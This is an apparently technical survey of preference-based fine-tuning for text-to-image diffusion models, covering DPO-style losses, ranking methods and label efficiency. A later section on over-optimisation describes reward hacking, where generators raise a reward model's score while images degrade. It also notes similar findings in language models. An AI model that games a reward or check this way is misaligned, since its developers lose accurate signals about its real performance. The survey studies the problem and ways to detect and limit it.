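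*ToPO* (2026) ran a blind test in which 16 participants compared images from the generator SDXL without seeing the names of the methods, and could declare a tie. ToPO received most of the votes against both the original model and Diffusion-DPO for overall preference, visual appeal and faithfulness. Its automatic scores were also higher, including an ImageReward score of 1.032 compared with 0.934 for Diffusion-DPO. The agreement between human votes and automatic scores makes the result more convincing. However, ToPO optimises preferences directly, so its success doesn't show that people would also prefer images from a generator fine-tuned by group-relative training against a reward model.

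## Experiments that train directly on pairs and rankings

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a generator on a fixed collection of judged image pairs. Most later methods that learn directly from comparisons are variations on it. In blind tests, people have preferred images from generators trained this way. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from human choices, because training on labels from a program, or even random labels, also raises some scores.

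### From a choice to a loss

The method starts from the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred image w, with score r(w), beats the rejected image l:

P = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Suppose that a developer knew r and trained the generator to maximise the average score, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model:

E[r] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The best possible generator would multiply each image's original probability by a factor that grows with its score:

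p(x) = p_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x) = β · log[p(x)/p_ref(x)] + β · log Z

The score therefore depends on how much more probable the image has become. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so Z cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, which contains no reward model:

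−log σ(β · {log[p(w)/p_ref(w)] − log[p(l)/p_ref(l)]})

A diffusion model can't calculate p, because it would have to add up every denoising path to the image, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. The program adds noise to each image and asks both the new network and the frozen copy to predict it. Each denoising step follows a bell curve, so its log-probability falls as the squared error grows. If the new network's error on an image is smaller than the frozen copy's, the image has probably become more likely. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, derive the resulting loss, in which e is the squared error and B a constant that includes β:

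−log σ(B · {[e_ref(w) − e(w)] − [e_ref(l) − e(l)]})

Suppose B is 2,500 and the frozen copy's average squared error is 0.2000 on the preferred image and 0.2100 on the rejected one. The new network starts with the same errors, so P is 50% and the loss is 0.69. After some training, its errors are 0.1998 and 0.2102. The expression in curly brackets is now 0.0004, which raises P to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31.

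The frozen copy matters because some images are easier to denoise than others, whatever people think of them. An image with a plain background has a low error even if people find it dull. Subtracting the frozen copy's error removes this difference, so the loss depends only on what training has changed.

However, the loss can be just as low when the network has become worse at denoising both images. If the new errors were 0.2001 and 0.2105, for example, the expression would still be 0.0004 and the loss still 0.31. Widening the gap also always lowers the loss further, however large the gap already is. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, used a closely related loss and found that image quality deteriorated after several steps. They fixed this by limiting how much the network could lower the loss by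 getting worse on the rejected side.

### Live choices and single likes

D3PO, also from 2023, treats each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does, and applies the DPO formula to single steps. People can give feedback during training by choosing between images that the generator makes as it learns. Their choices therefore concern its current faults, but training has to wait for people to choose.

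Diffusion-KTO, from Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, needs only a like or dislike for each image. It maximises

σ(±{B · [e_ref(x) − e(x)] − q})

with a plus sign for liked images and a minus sign for disliked ones. The reference point q reflects how far the generator has moved on unrelated images. In the example above, the preferred image's error fell by 0.0002, so with q at zero the expression is σ(0.5), or 0.62, if the user liked it. If the user disliked it, the expression is 0.38, and training pushes the error back up.

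Diffusion-KTO also gives little influence to the labels that most contradict the network, because the curve flattens at both ends. In DPO, as in training a reward model, these labels have the most influence. Limiting their influence is useful when the label is a careless click, but it slows learning when the network is wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using likes and dislikes derived from Pick-a-Pic comparisons. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison and as disliked otherwise, which gave 237,530 liked images and 690,538 disliked ones. A good image that lost its only comparison to an excellent one therefore counted as disliked. The experiment shows that the method can work without information about which images were paired, but not how well it would work with likes from a website, where people see one image at a time.

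The human test used 100 prompts and raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who didn't know which method had made each image. They preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original model in 75% of comparisons, to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images in 72%, and to the released Diffusion-DPO model in 69%. Li and colleagues collected 300 responses in total. If each comparison received 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the 69% figure is about 60% to 78%.

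This is good evidence that training on people's choices can produce images that other people prefer. It is weaker evidence that training on likes works better than training on pairs, because the two models also had different training settings. The raters didn't judge D3PO, so only automatic scores show Diffusion-KTO beating it.

### What a ranking adds

Diffusion-DPO can train separately on each of the six pairs in a ranking of four images. RankDPO, the method in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, trains on all six together and gives some pairs more weight. Its loss is the sum over all pairs of

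−Δ · log σ(B · {[e_ref(w) − e(w)] − [e_ref(l) − e(l)]})

The weight Δ depends on each image's rank k and on φ, the share of its comparisons that it won:

Δ = |2^φ(w) − 2^φ(l)| · |1/log(1 + k_w) − 1/log(1 + k_l)|

Suppose five judges compare every pair of the four images. Each image takes part in 15 comparisons, and the images win 13, 9, 6 and 2 times respectively. The pair containing the first- and last-ranked images gets 3.6 times the weight of the first and second, and 27 times the weight of the third and last. The three pairs that include the top image receive 86% of the total weight. RankDPO therefore learns mainly what separates the favourite from the rest, and the order of the others has little effect.

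The RankDPO team generated images for 58,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts with four newer generators, including SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Training raised GenEval accuracy from 55% to 61% for SDXL and from 70% to 74% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which its developers had already trained on 3 million human preferences. The team also compared several kinds of training for SDXL on DPG-Bench, a set of prompts averaging 67 words. One program answered questions about whether each image matched its prompt, and another scored visual quality.

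| Training of SDXL | Faithfulness | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, new images, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on winners, new images | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic images, human labels | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| DPO, new images, labels from five reward models | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, images from SDXL only | 78.40 | 0.74 |
| RankDPO, new images | 79.26 | 0.81 |

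RankDPO improved faithfulness by 4.61 points, while DPO with the same images and labels improved it by 4.19. The ranking objective thus accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement, and a second training run might not reproduce a difference that small. Random labels raised the score by one point, about half as much as DPO with human labels did, so a higher score after preference training doesn't prove that the generator has learned anyone's preferences. Because the random labels came with newer images, the comparison doesn't establish how much of the gain from human labels depends on the human choices.

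Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with the Plackett–Luce model uses a ranking more directly. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), a paper about generating product images for online shops, does this for images sorted into positives and negatives. Its ideal ranking puts every positive image ahead of every negative one.

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, argue that an order alone discards useful information, because first place might be a narrow win or an easy one. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, uses the scores themselves. It converts the scores r of N images for one prompt into shares that add up to 1, then subtracts the average share:

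w_i = e^(r_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(r_j/τ) − 1/N

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top image. If s_i is the frozen copy's error on an image minus the new network's error, the loss is

−Σ w_i s_i + (λ/N) · Σ s_i²

The first term rewards improvement on good images and deterioration on bad ones, while the second limits both. The loss is lowest when s_i equals N · w_i/(2λ). If four images have shares of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, their weights are 0.30, 0, −0.10 and −0.20. With λ at 100, the targets for s are 0.006, 0, −0.002 and −0.004. Moving past these targets increases the loss, which avoids one of the weaknesses of DPO.

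Wang and colleagues grouped Pick-a-Pic images by prompt and tested how much each kind of information contributed. The table shows average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts.

| Training | Information used | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| RankDPO, reimplemented | Ranking | 21.64 | 0.40 |
| LAIR | Order only | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| LAIR | Winner only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
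| LAIR | Full scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Training with only the winner identified produced about 95% of the rise in ImageReward. Training on the full order, with evenly spaced scores, did worse than using the winner alone. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because evenly spaced scores can also change the size of the weights and therefore how strongly training changes the generator. Still, neither experiment gives much reason to pay people to rank the images below first place.

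LAIR also raised GenEval accuracy from 42% to 51% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 55% to 59% for SDXL. Diffusion-DPO reached 57% on SDXL. GenEval accuracy is fairly independent of the training labels. But SDXL's counting accuracy fell from 43% to 40% with LAIR. Wang and colleagues used no human judges.

### Rankings that no person made

RankDPO used five automated judges: HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, ImageReward and VQAScore, which estimates how well an image fits its prompt. LAIR took its scores from PickScore, even though people had already judged pairs of the same images. These experiments therefore test whether a generator can learn from a reward model's scores, not what it could learn from human rankings.

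Human preferences still influence training indirectly, because most of these scorers learned from human choices. But any bias that the five scorers share becomes part of the training target, and averaging their outputs won't remove it.

Automatic tests can't fully detect this problem. On VQAScore, one of the DPG-Bench measures, RankDPO raised SDXL's score from 84.3 to 87.5, but that rise is partly circular because VQAScore also helped to label RankDPO's training data.

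In the RankDPO paper's human evaluation, people compared images for 450 DPG-Bench prompts and preferred RankDPO to both the original SDXL and SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic. This supports the claim that people like RankDPO's results, but it doesn't show that training on rankings helped, because the Diffusion-DPO model learned from different images and labels. Testing that would require a comparison with plain DPO trained on RankDPO's own data, which the evaluation didn't include.

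To find out what human rankings add, researchers could ask people to rank four images for each of several thousand prompts. They could train one copy of a generator on the winners, another on the separate pairs and a third on the full rankings, then have different people compare the results. Collecting full rankings would be worthwhile only if training on them improved the generator enough, compared with training on the winners alone, to justify the extra time spent ranking.

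### Training with fewer human labels

Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 850,000 pairs without ties. Several teams have tried to get similar results with fewer.

Yang and colleagues kept 5,000 of these pairs. Their method, FiFA, gives a pair higher priority if PickScore gives its two images very different scores, if a language model rates the prompt as clear and harmless, and if the prompt is unlike the others. Selecting the pairs and training SDXL on them took 18.3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 1,760 hours to train on the full dataset.

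Three people judged images for each of 400 prompts, answering Wallace and colleagues' questions about overall quality, appearance and faithfulness. They preferred FiFA overall 54.8% of the time and the released Diffusion-DPO model 37.0%. If each prompt produced one verdict, FiFA won about 60% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 65%. The two models had nearly the same PickScore, at 23.17 and 23.10, so a small difference in an automatic score can accompany a clear human preference.

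FiFA reduces computing but not the need for human labels, because PickScore had to be trained on the full set of choices before it could select the best 5,000 pairs. The training runs being compared also used different batch sizes and numbers of steps, so the choice of pairs may not explain all of FiFA's advantage.

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, used fewer human labels. They trained the generator on 50,000 randomly chosen human-labeled pairs, or 6% of the total, and then used it to label its own images. The generator made eight images for each new prompt, and the program ranked them by how much better the trained network denoised them than the original did. Under DPO, this difference is a reward score. The best and worst images formed a new pair, and the program mixed these pairs with human-labeled ones for the next round of training.

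| SDXL | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 22.13 | 0.69 |
| First stage, human pairs only | 50,000 | 22.40 | 0.87 |
| After two rounds of self-labelling | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.98 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 800,000 | 22.59 | 0.93 |

The most useful result is arguably from the first stage, where ordinary Diffusion-DPO used 6% of the human pairs and achieved 59% of the full dataset's gain in PickScore and 74% of its gain in ImageReward. Self-labelling raised the scores further, but it can only extend what the generator has already learned from people, including its mistakes. When He and colleagues left out the human pairs in the second round, the scores were lower and images from different seeds became similar. They report reward-model scores but no human judgements, so it is unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

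Cheng Xian and colleagues replaced preference pairs with a million captioned images, for which a language model wrote false captions, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, except that it compares a correct and a false caption for the same image. On one set of prompts, the trained model's images got a higher PickScore than those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 83% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same captioned images reached 76%, so the false captions added only seven percentage points.

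False captions can teach a generator to follow instructions, but not which of two faithful images looks better. In another experiment, Cheng Xian and colleagues trained on only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic. This training still depended on human preferences because people had chosen the winners, although they describe it as using no human annotation.

PrefLens, the method that adds altered copies of preferred images, started from only 7,459 human pairs. Bansal and colleagues had three annotators rank images from the original model, from Diffusion-DPO trained on the human pairs, and from Diffusion-DPO trained on the expanded set. They ran six tests, using two generators and 100 prompts from each of three collections. The model trained only on the human pairs came first more often than the original in four tests, but the original had a better average rank in five. Training on so few pairs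 evidently had little effect.

The PrefLens version came first for between 49% and 78% of prompts. The extra training pairs taught the generator to avoid blur, noise, distortion and similar damage, and people evidently liked the result. But almost anyone would prefer an intact image to a damaged copy, so it may have mattered little that people had chosen the originals. One could test this by making damaged copies of the rejected images instead. If the generator improved just as much, the human labels would be unnecessary.

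| Method | Human preference labels | Computing or data | Did people judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO on SDXL | 850,000 | 1,760 GPU hours | Yes, in comparisons with FiFA and RankDPO |
| FiFA on SDXL | 5,000 for training, 850,000 for the filter | 18 GPU hours | Yes, 400 prompts |
| RankDPO on SDXL | No new ones | 16 days on a faster GPU, mostly for making and labelling images | Yes, 450 prompts |
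| SAIL on SDXL | 50,000 | 240,000 generated images | No |
| False captions | None | 1 million captioned images | No |
| PrefLens | 7,459 | 100 altered copies per pair before selection | Yes, 300 prompts |

### Old pairs and new generators

Pick-a-Pic's images came from generators such as an early version of SDXL and Dreamlike, a modified Stable Diffusion 1.5. One objection is that training on these images teaches a new generator the faults of old ones. Diffusion-DPO rewards a generator for reproducing the winner, even if both images are poor. If the winner has six fingers on one hand and the loser has seven, the generator is trained to favor six. The RankDPO paper adds that the old images are 512 pixels across, while most recent generators produce 1,024. Cheng Xian and colleagues warn that preferences collected for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may no longer work for version 3.

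Training on pairs partly protects the network from learning flaws that both images share. If both have the same blurry background, training makes the network better at reproducing it in the winner and worse at reproducing it in the loser, and the two effects roughly cancel. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners would teach the blur. But the effects don't cancel for qualities that winners have more often, such as the saturated colours that users may have liked at the time.

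RankDPO's experiments suggest that the source of the training images matters. With the same method and source of labels, visual quality rose from 0.72 to 0.74 when the images came from SDXL alone, and to 0.81 when they came from four generators. A generator can therefore pick up the look of other generators' images, which can improve or worsen its output depending on how good those images are.

Newer images alone aren't enough, however. The images in the PrefLens study's 7,459 human preference pairs came from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. When Bansal and colleagues trained SDXL on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO, the trained model won 47% of automatic comparisons with the original, versus 52% after training on Pick-a-Pic. But the new dataset was much smaller than Pick-a-Pic, and the scorers had learned mostly from older images, so this result is weak evidence about the value of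 new images in a larger collection.

If PickScore or ImageReward labels the new images, the labels still reflect old preferences, because both models learned from choices between old images. SAIL has a similar limitation, since its generator labels new images using preferences learned from old pairs. D3PO avoids both problems by asking people to judge the generator's current images, but people have to do this again for every new model.

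Some faults come from the prompts instead of the images. Yang and colleagues made 200 images for each of three prompts, including "a woman standing", and three of the researchers labelled nudity and other harmful content. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 increased the rate of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt. FiFA, which filters out prompts that request such content, reduced the rate below the original model's. Generating new images for the same unfiltered prompts wouldn't solve this problem.

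Collecting new pairs for each generator may cost less than Pick-a-Pic's size implies. At five cents each, 50,000 judgements cost $2,500, and SAIL's first stage suggests they could provide more than half the benefit of the full dataset. That estimate is based on PickScore and ImageReward scores, so a developer would still need to pay people to compare the trained model with the original.

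## Experiments in which the score rises and the images get worse

A generator trained to raise a reward model's score can keep raising it after people stop seeing improvement, or while the images get visibly worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Several teams have observed it in image generators and tested ways to prevent it, but most relied on AI judges to decide when the images had got worse.

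### Why an accurate scorer can fail

Reward models learn from images that existing generators produced. Suppose that people's liking for an image equals 2v − v², where v is the vividness of its colours. Liking is 0 for a grey image (v = 0), peaks at 1 when v is 1, and falls back to 0 when v is 2. If v is between 0 and 0.8 in all the training images, people always prefer the more vivid image, and a score of 1.4v fits the data fairly well and ranks every pair in that range correctly. But the score keeps rising after v = 1, so training a generator to raise it can push v past that point. At v = 2, the generator's images score twice as high as the ideal ones, but people like them no more than grey ones.

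Testing the scorer on more ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because those pairs cover the same range of colours. Real reward models may have many similar weaknesses, and training tends to steer the generator towards them because exploiting them raises the score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of people. As training moved a model away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and original models, the gain in gold score is roughly

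R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. According to this formula, the whole gain is gone once the model has moved 2.7 times the best distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best distance must also depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from.

Training directly on preference pairs, as Diffusion-DPO does, doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits language models trained without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging their outputs.

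### Oversaturated colours and malformed objects

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of over-optimisation in image generation. The researchers trained versions of the generator Janus-Pro on three separate rewards: HPS, which predicts human preference; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They trained a fourth version on HPS and the detector together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight automatic scores.

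Each reward mainly improved the scores that measure similar things. HPS training raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. Scores under HPS training started to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training with the detector or ORM improved that reward's own score but lowered preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. PickScore, which no run used as a reward, did not rise consistently in any of them.

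Training with HPS produced striking but oversaturated colours, while training with the detector and ORM produced simple scenes built around a central object. All four versions made malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see whether existing scorers detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. People had labelled one image in each pair as fault-free and the other as faulty. The table shows how often each scorer gave the fault-free image the higher score.

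| Scorer | Fault-free image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy (tie = half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

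With 202 pairs, the accuracy of HPS is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor did significantly worse than guessing, so training on it could encourage faults. The detector's main problem was that it gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs, so training on it would usually neither reward nor punish a fault. When its scores differed, the fault-free image got the better score 78% of the time.

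Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward for this task. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic faults. A program improved the wording of the question by analysing the model's mistakes on labelled images and testing new versions. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The tuning used about 200 labelled images, so the 80% accuracy would be too high an estimate if any of them were also in the test pairs.

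The team then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. The prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o graded the images. Consistency with the prompt counted for 70% of the score, realism for 20% and aesthetics for 10%.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
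|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

GPT-4o graded the smaller HPS-trained model above its original on all three qualities, including realism, so by those grades training improved its images overall, despite the faults. The larger model is a clearer case of over-optimisation. Its aesthetic grade rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its realism grade fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and its total fell below the original's. ArtifactReward improved the total in every case, mostly through realism. No people compared the trained generators.

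The results may also not carry over to diffusion and flow models, because Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text.

### The same failure in flow models

In the DiT-Reward paper, Yang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a flow model, once with DiT-Reward as the reward and once with HPSv3. Both runs used the same settings, including a KL penalty with β = 0.01. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash separately graded images for 2,048 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

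The DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. If this gain is read as a Bradley–Terry difference, people would choose the trained model's images over the original model's 99.8% of the time. The AI judges' grades improved much less. Over 18 checkpoints, GPT-5's average grade was 7.41 for the DiT-Reward run and 7.18 for the HPSv3 run, compared with 7.29 for the original model. Gemini's averages for both runs were above the original model's, at 7.02 and 6.61 compared with 6.53. The DiT-Reward score kept rising after the judges' grades had peaked.

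By about step 1,020, both runs had visible faults. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, and spurious details accumulated. The HPSv3 images also became too saturated, while the DiT-Reward images had muted colours and extra faces, and matched the prompt less closely. The similar timing is only weak evidence about reward models in general, because the two scorers learned from the same data and each trained only one generator. Yang and colleagues identified the faults by looking at examples, without a blind test.

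Rewards for legible text can fail more obviously. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes generators whose lettering filled more and more of the picture until the rest of the scene was lost. In *GDRO* (2026), a text-reading program gave different scores to three training methods, but people comparing the accuracy of the text mostly judged it a tie. So some of the higher scores came from text that was easier for the program to read but no more accurate to a person.

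### Loss of variety

Preference training can reduce variety even when the reward model is right. Suppose a generator draws half its cats as photographs and half as paintings, and the paintings score 0.5 points higher because people choose them 62% of the time. The best generator under a KL penalty multiplies each image's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the image's score and β is the penalty's weight. With β at 1, it would draw 62% paintings. With β at 0.1, it would draw 99.3% paintings, and without a penalty it would draw only paintings.

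When Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of Flow-GRPO's preference experiment, variety collapsed but image quality didn't fall. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of "a dog washing dishes" became cartoonish and oversaturated as the reward rose under DDPO and a later variant. Their own method first trains only a few early denoising steps and gradually adds more. Partway through generation, it abandons unpromising images and branches from promising ones. It achieved a higher CLIP score than the other methods at the same level of variety.

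That comparison measured variety with the Inception Score, which depends on what kinds of object a classifier recognises, so the score could easily miss a generator that always draws the same dog in the same pose. A more direct measure is the average difference between several images of one prompt, which *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calculated with two networks that compare images. FID is less suitable because, as *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) shows, it can give a better score to a narrow set of images close to the original average than to an equally varied set that has shifted away from it.

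*GARDO* (2025) tries to preserve variety by increasing the reward for good images that differ from the others in their group. It multiplies the reward instead of adding a bonus, so a strange but bad image gains nothing. All these measurements are automatic, but people could test for a loss of variety by comparing sets of images, as in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues.

### Staying close to the original model

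A KL penalty is the most common protection against over-optimisation, and it often seems to help, judging by automatic scores. In *PRDP* (2024), DDPO over-optimised an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, while a method with a strong KL penalty improved that score considerably without lowering HPSv2 or PickScore. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adjusted the penalty during training, and DiffusionNFT then produced fewer blank white backgrounds.

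It is less clear whether the penalty does more than slow training down. Liu and colleagues found that with a suitable penalty, the generator took longer to train but reached the same reward as without one and kept its image quality. Stopping early would not have achieved this. In the 2022 language-model experiments, however, a penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the original model but did not measurably improve the gold score.

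The type of reward may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from rewards for correct objects and text, which a generator can satisfy with normal-looking pictures. A preference score has no natural point at which it is fully satisfied, and in Yang and colleagues' runs the penalty didn't prevent visible faults.

Choosing the strength of the penalty takes a lot of computing time. The 2024 study of reward and diversity tried eight strengths with two generators and two reward models. Each run took four hours on eight data-centre GPUs, so the full set would take about 1,000 GPU hours. The best strength depended on the generator. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) got good results on a version of FLUX.2 with β at 0.001, a tenth of the value in the DiT-Reward runs. Neither study used human judgements to choose the value.

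### Stopping before the damage

Early stopping is simpler. The developer keeps a checkpoint from before the images got worse. None of these experiments tested a stopping rule based on human votes, although people are the obvious judges of when the images got worse.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, used GPT-4o to check at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse. If it found any, the program removed the reward responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and each check cost $0.015.

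That accuracy is good for one check but may be too low for a long training run. If GPT-4o wrongly raised the alarm in 9.5% of checks on a healthy generator, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks would be 86%. A developer could have a person confirm each alarm before discarding any training.

### Using several rewards

Adding rewards should make exploitation harder, because an image that exploits a flaw in one scorer may not score well on the others. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, combining HPS with the detector gave steadier improvements than using either alone, but the images still had unrealistic colours and malformed objects.

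Ba and colleagues argue that a weighted sum is flawed because it sets one target for all prompts, even though the highest score a good image can reach varies by prompt. Training toward an unreachable target makes the generator more likely to exploit the scorer. For each prompt, their method generates 50 images in advance and uses those that no other image beats on every score as the target.

Ten people compared images generated from DiffusionDB prompts. They preferred the new method's images to the original model's 76% of the time, to those from a weighted sum of four rewards 80% of the time, and to those from the best single reward 61% of the time. The study used 300 prompts, but all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/93, so each comparison probably had only 93 judgments. The 95% interval for the 61% would then be about 51% to 71%. These results are good evidence that the method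 improves on the original model, but much weaker evidence that it needs more than one reward.

### Fault detectors and changing rewards

ArtifactReward directly targets faults that other rewards miss, but a generator trained with it may learn to exploit it too. The higher realism grades from GPT-4o suggest that this didn't happen to a serious extent in Hong and colleagues' runs, though only a human comparison could confirm this.

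Another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the generator changes. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains a scorer to distinguish the generator's current images from good reference images, so a trick that raises the score early in training may stop working later. In a human evaluation with PickScore as the starting reward, this method beat Flow-GRPO on image quality 70% of the time. According to the paper, PickScore training still tended to sacrifice quality, so updating the scorer didn't remove its bias completely.

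### Explicit checklists

A checklist replaces one unexplained score with a series of questions about the image. Two studies that tested this idea share authors with Hong and colleagues' study, so the three aren't fully independent.

*AutoRubric-T2I* learns its checklist from just 256 human choices. A vision-language model explains why people preferred one image to another and turns its explanations into general rules. A statistical model then keeps the 20 or so rules that best predict the choices and weights each one. Pairs that the checklist gets wrong lead to new rules. During training, a smaller vision-language model estimates how likely an image is to satisfy each rule.

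When asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after 500 steps of training on HPSv3, added a person to the picture and still got a high HPSv3 score. The checklist is meant to prevent this kind of error. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a faithfulness benchmark, HPSv3 training lowered the generator's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while checklist training raised it to 62.7. But on TIIF, another faithfulness benchmark, both rewards helped. HPSv3 raised the score from 65.3 to 68.8, and the checklist raised it to 71.6.

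Thirty graduate students also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the checklist-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported interval of 40.7% to 48.9% was calculated as if all 600 choices were independent. If choices about the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 32% to 57%, which is still above chance. The test doesn't measure how often people would choose the checklist model over the original in a direct comparison.

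The rules are easy to inspect. One of them accepts wrong text or object counts if the picture looks much better overall. A developer who cares about faithfulness can delete that rule, but couldn't easily remove the same bias from HPSv3. But every image needs 20 separate checks, which take about 21 times as much computation as a typical reward model built on a vision-language model.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) write a new checklist of questions for every prompt. If the prompt is "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the questions cover the cat, its colour, the chair and so on. Some questions depend on others. If the image has no cat, it also fails the question about the cat's colour, so a red chair can't earn credit by mistake. The vision-language model that answers the questions during training matched a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions.

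The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 prompts from real users. Training on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33%, but the checklist score fell by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% but did not improve PickScore or HPSv3. The main method therefore adds the checklist score and PickScore, after putting them on the same scale so that neither dominates.

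Gemini 3 Flash compared the trained models with the original on 1,000 new prompts. People then made 1,899 blind choices, each between the combined model and one of the others. Except for the combined model's result, the human preference results in the table are Bradley–Terry estimates of how each model would do against the original.

| Training reward | Win rate against the original, Gemini | Win rate against the original, people |
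|---|---|---|
| Checklist and PickScore | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| PickScore | 52.2% | about 50% |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | about 43% |
| Weighted sum of four reward models | 38.2% | about 35% |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | about 6% |

This is some of the best human evidence that optimising a preference score can make images worse. HPSv3's estimate is uncertain (95% interval about 35% to 51%), but the results for ImageReward and the weighted sum are clearly below 50%. ImageReward had improved Stable Diffusion 1.4 when Xu and colleagues used it with ReFL, so a reward that helps an older generator can badly damage a newer one under longer or stronger training. The results also depend on the generator, as Gemini rated HPSv3 and the weighted sum about equal to the original with FLUX.1-dev.

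The combined model's improvement is modest. It received 55.9% of 760 votes, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 59% if the votes are independent. The team added 496 of those votes because the first result was close to 50%, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely.

### How often people need to check

The number of training steps is a poor guide to when people should check the images. The HPS-trained Janus-Pro started to collapse soon after step 1,200, and Yang and colleagues saw faults near step 1,020, but the chef's hat had gone wrong by step 500. The trained model's distance from the original is probably a better guide, and a program can estimate it during training.

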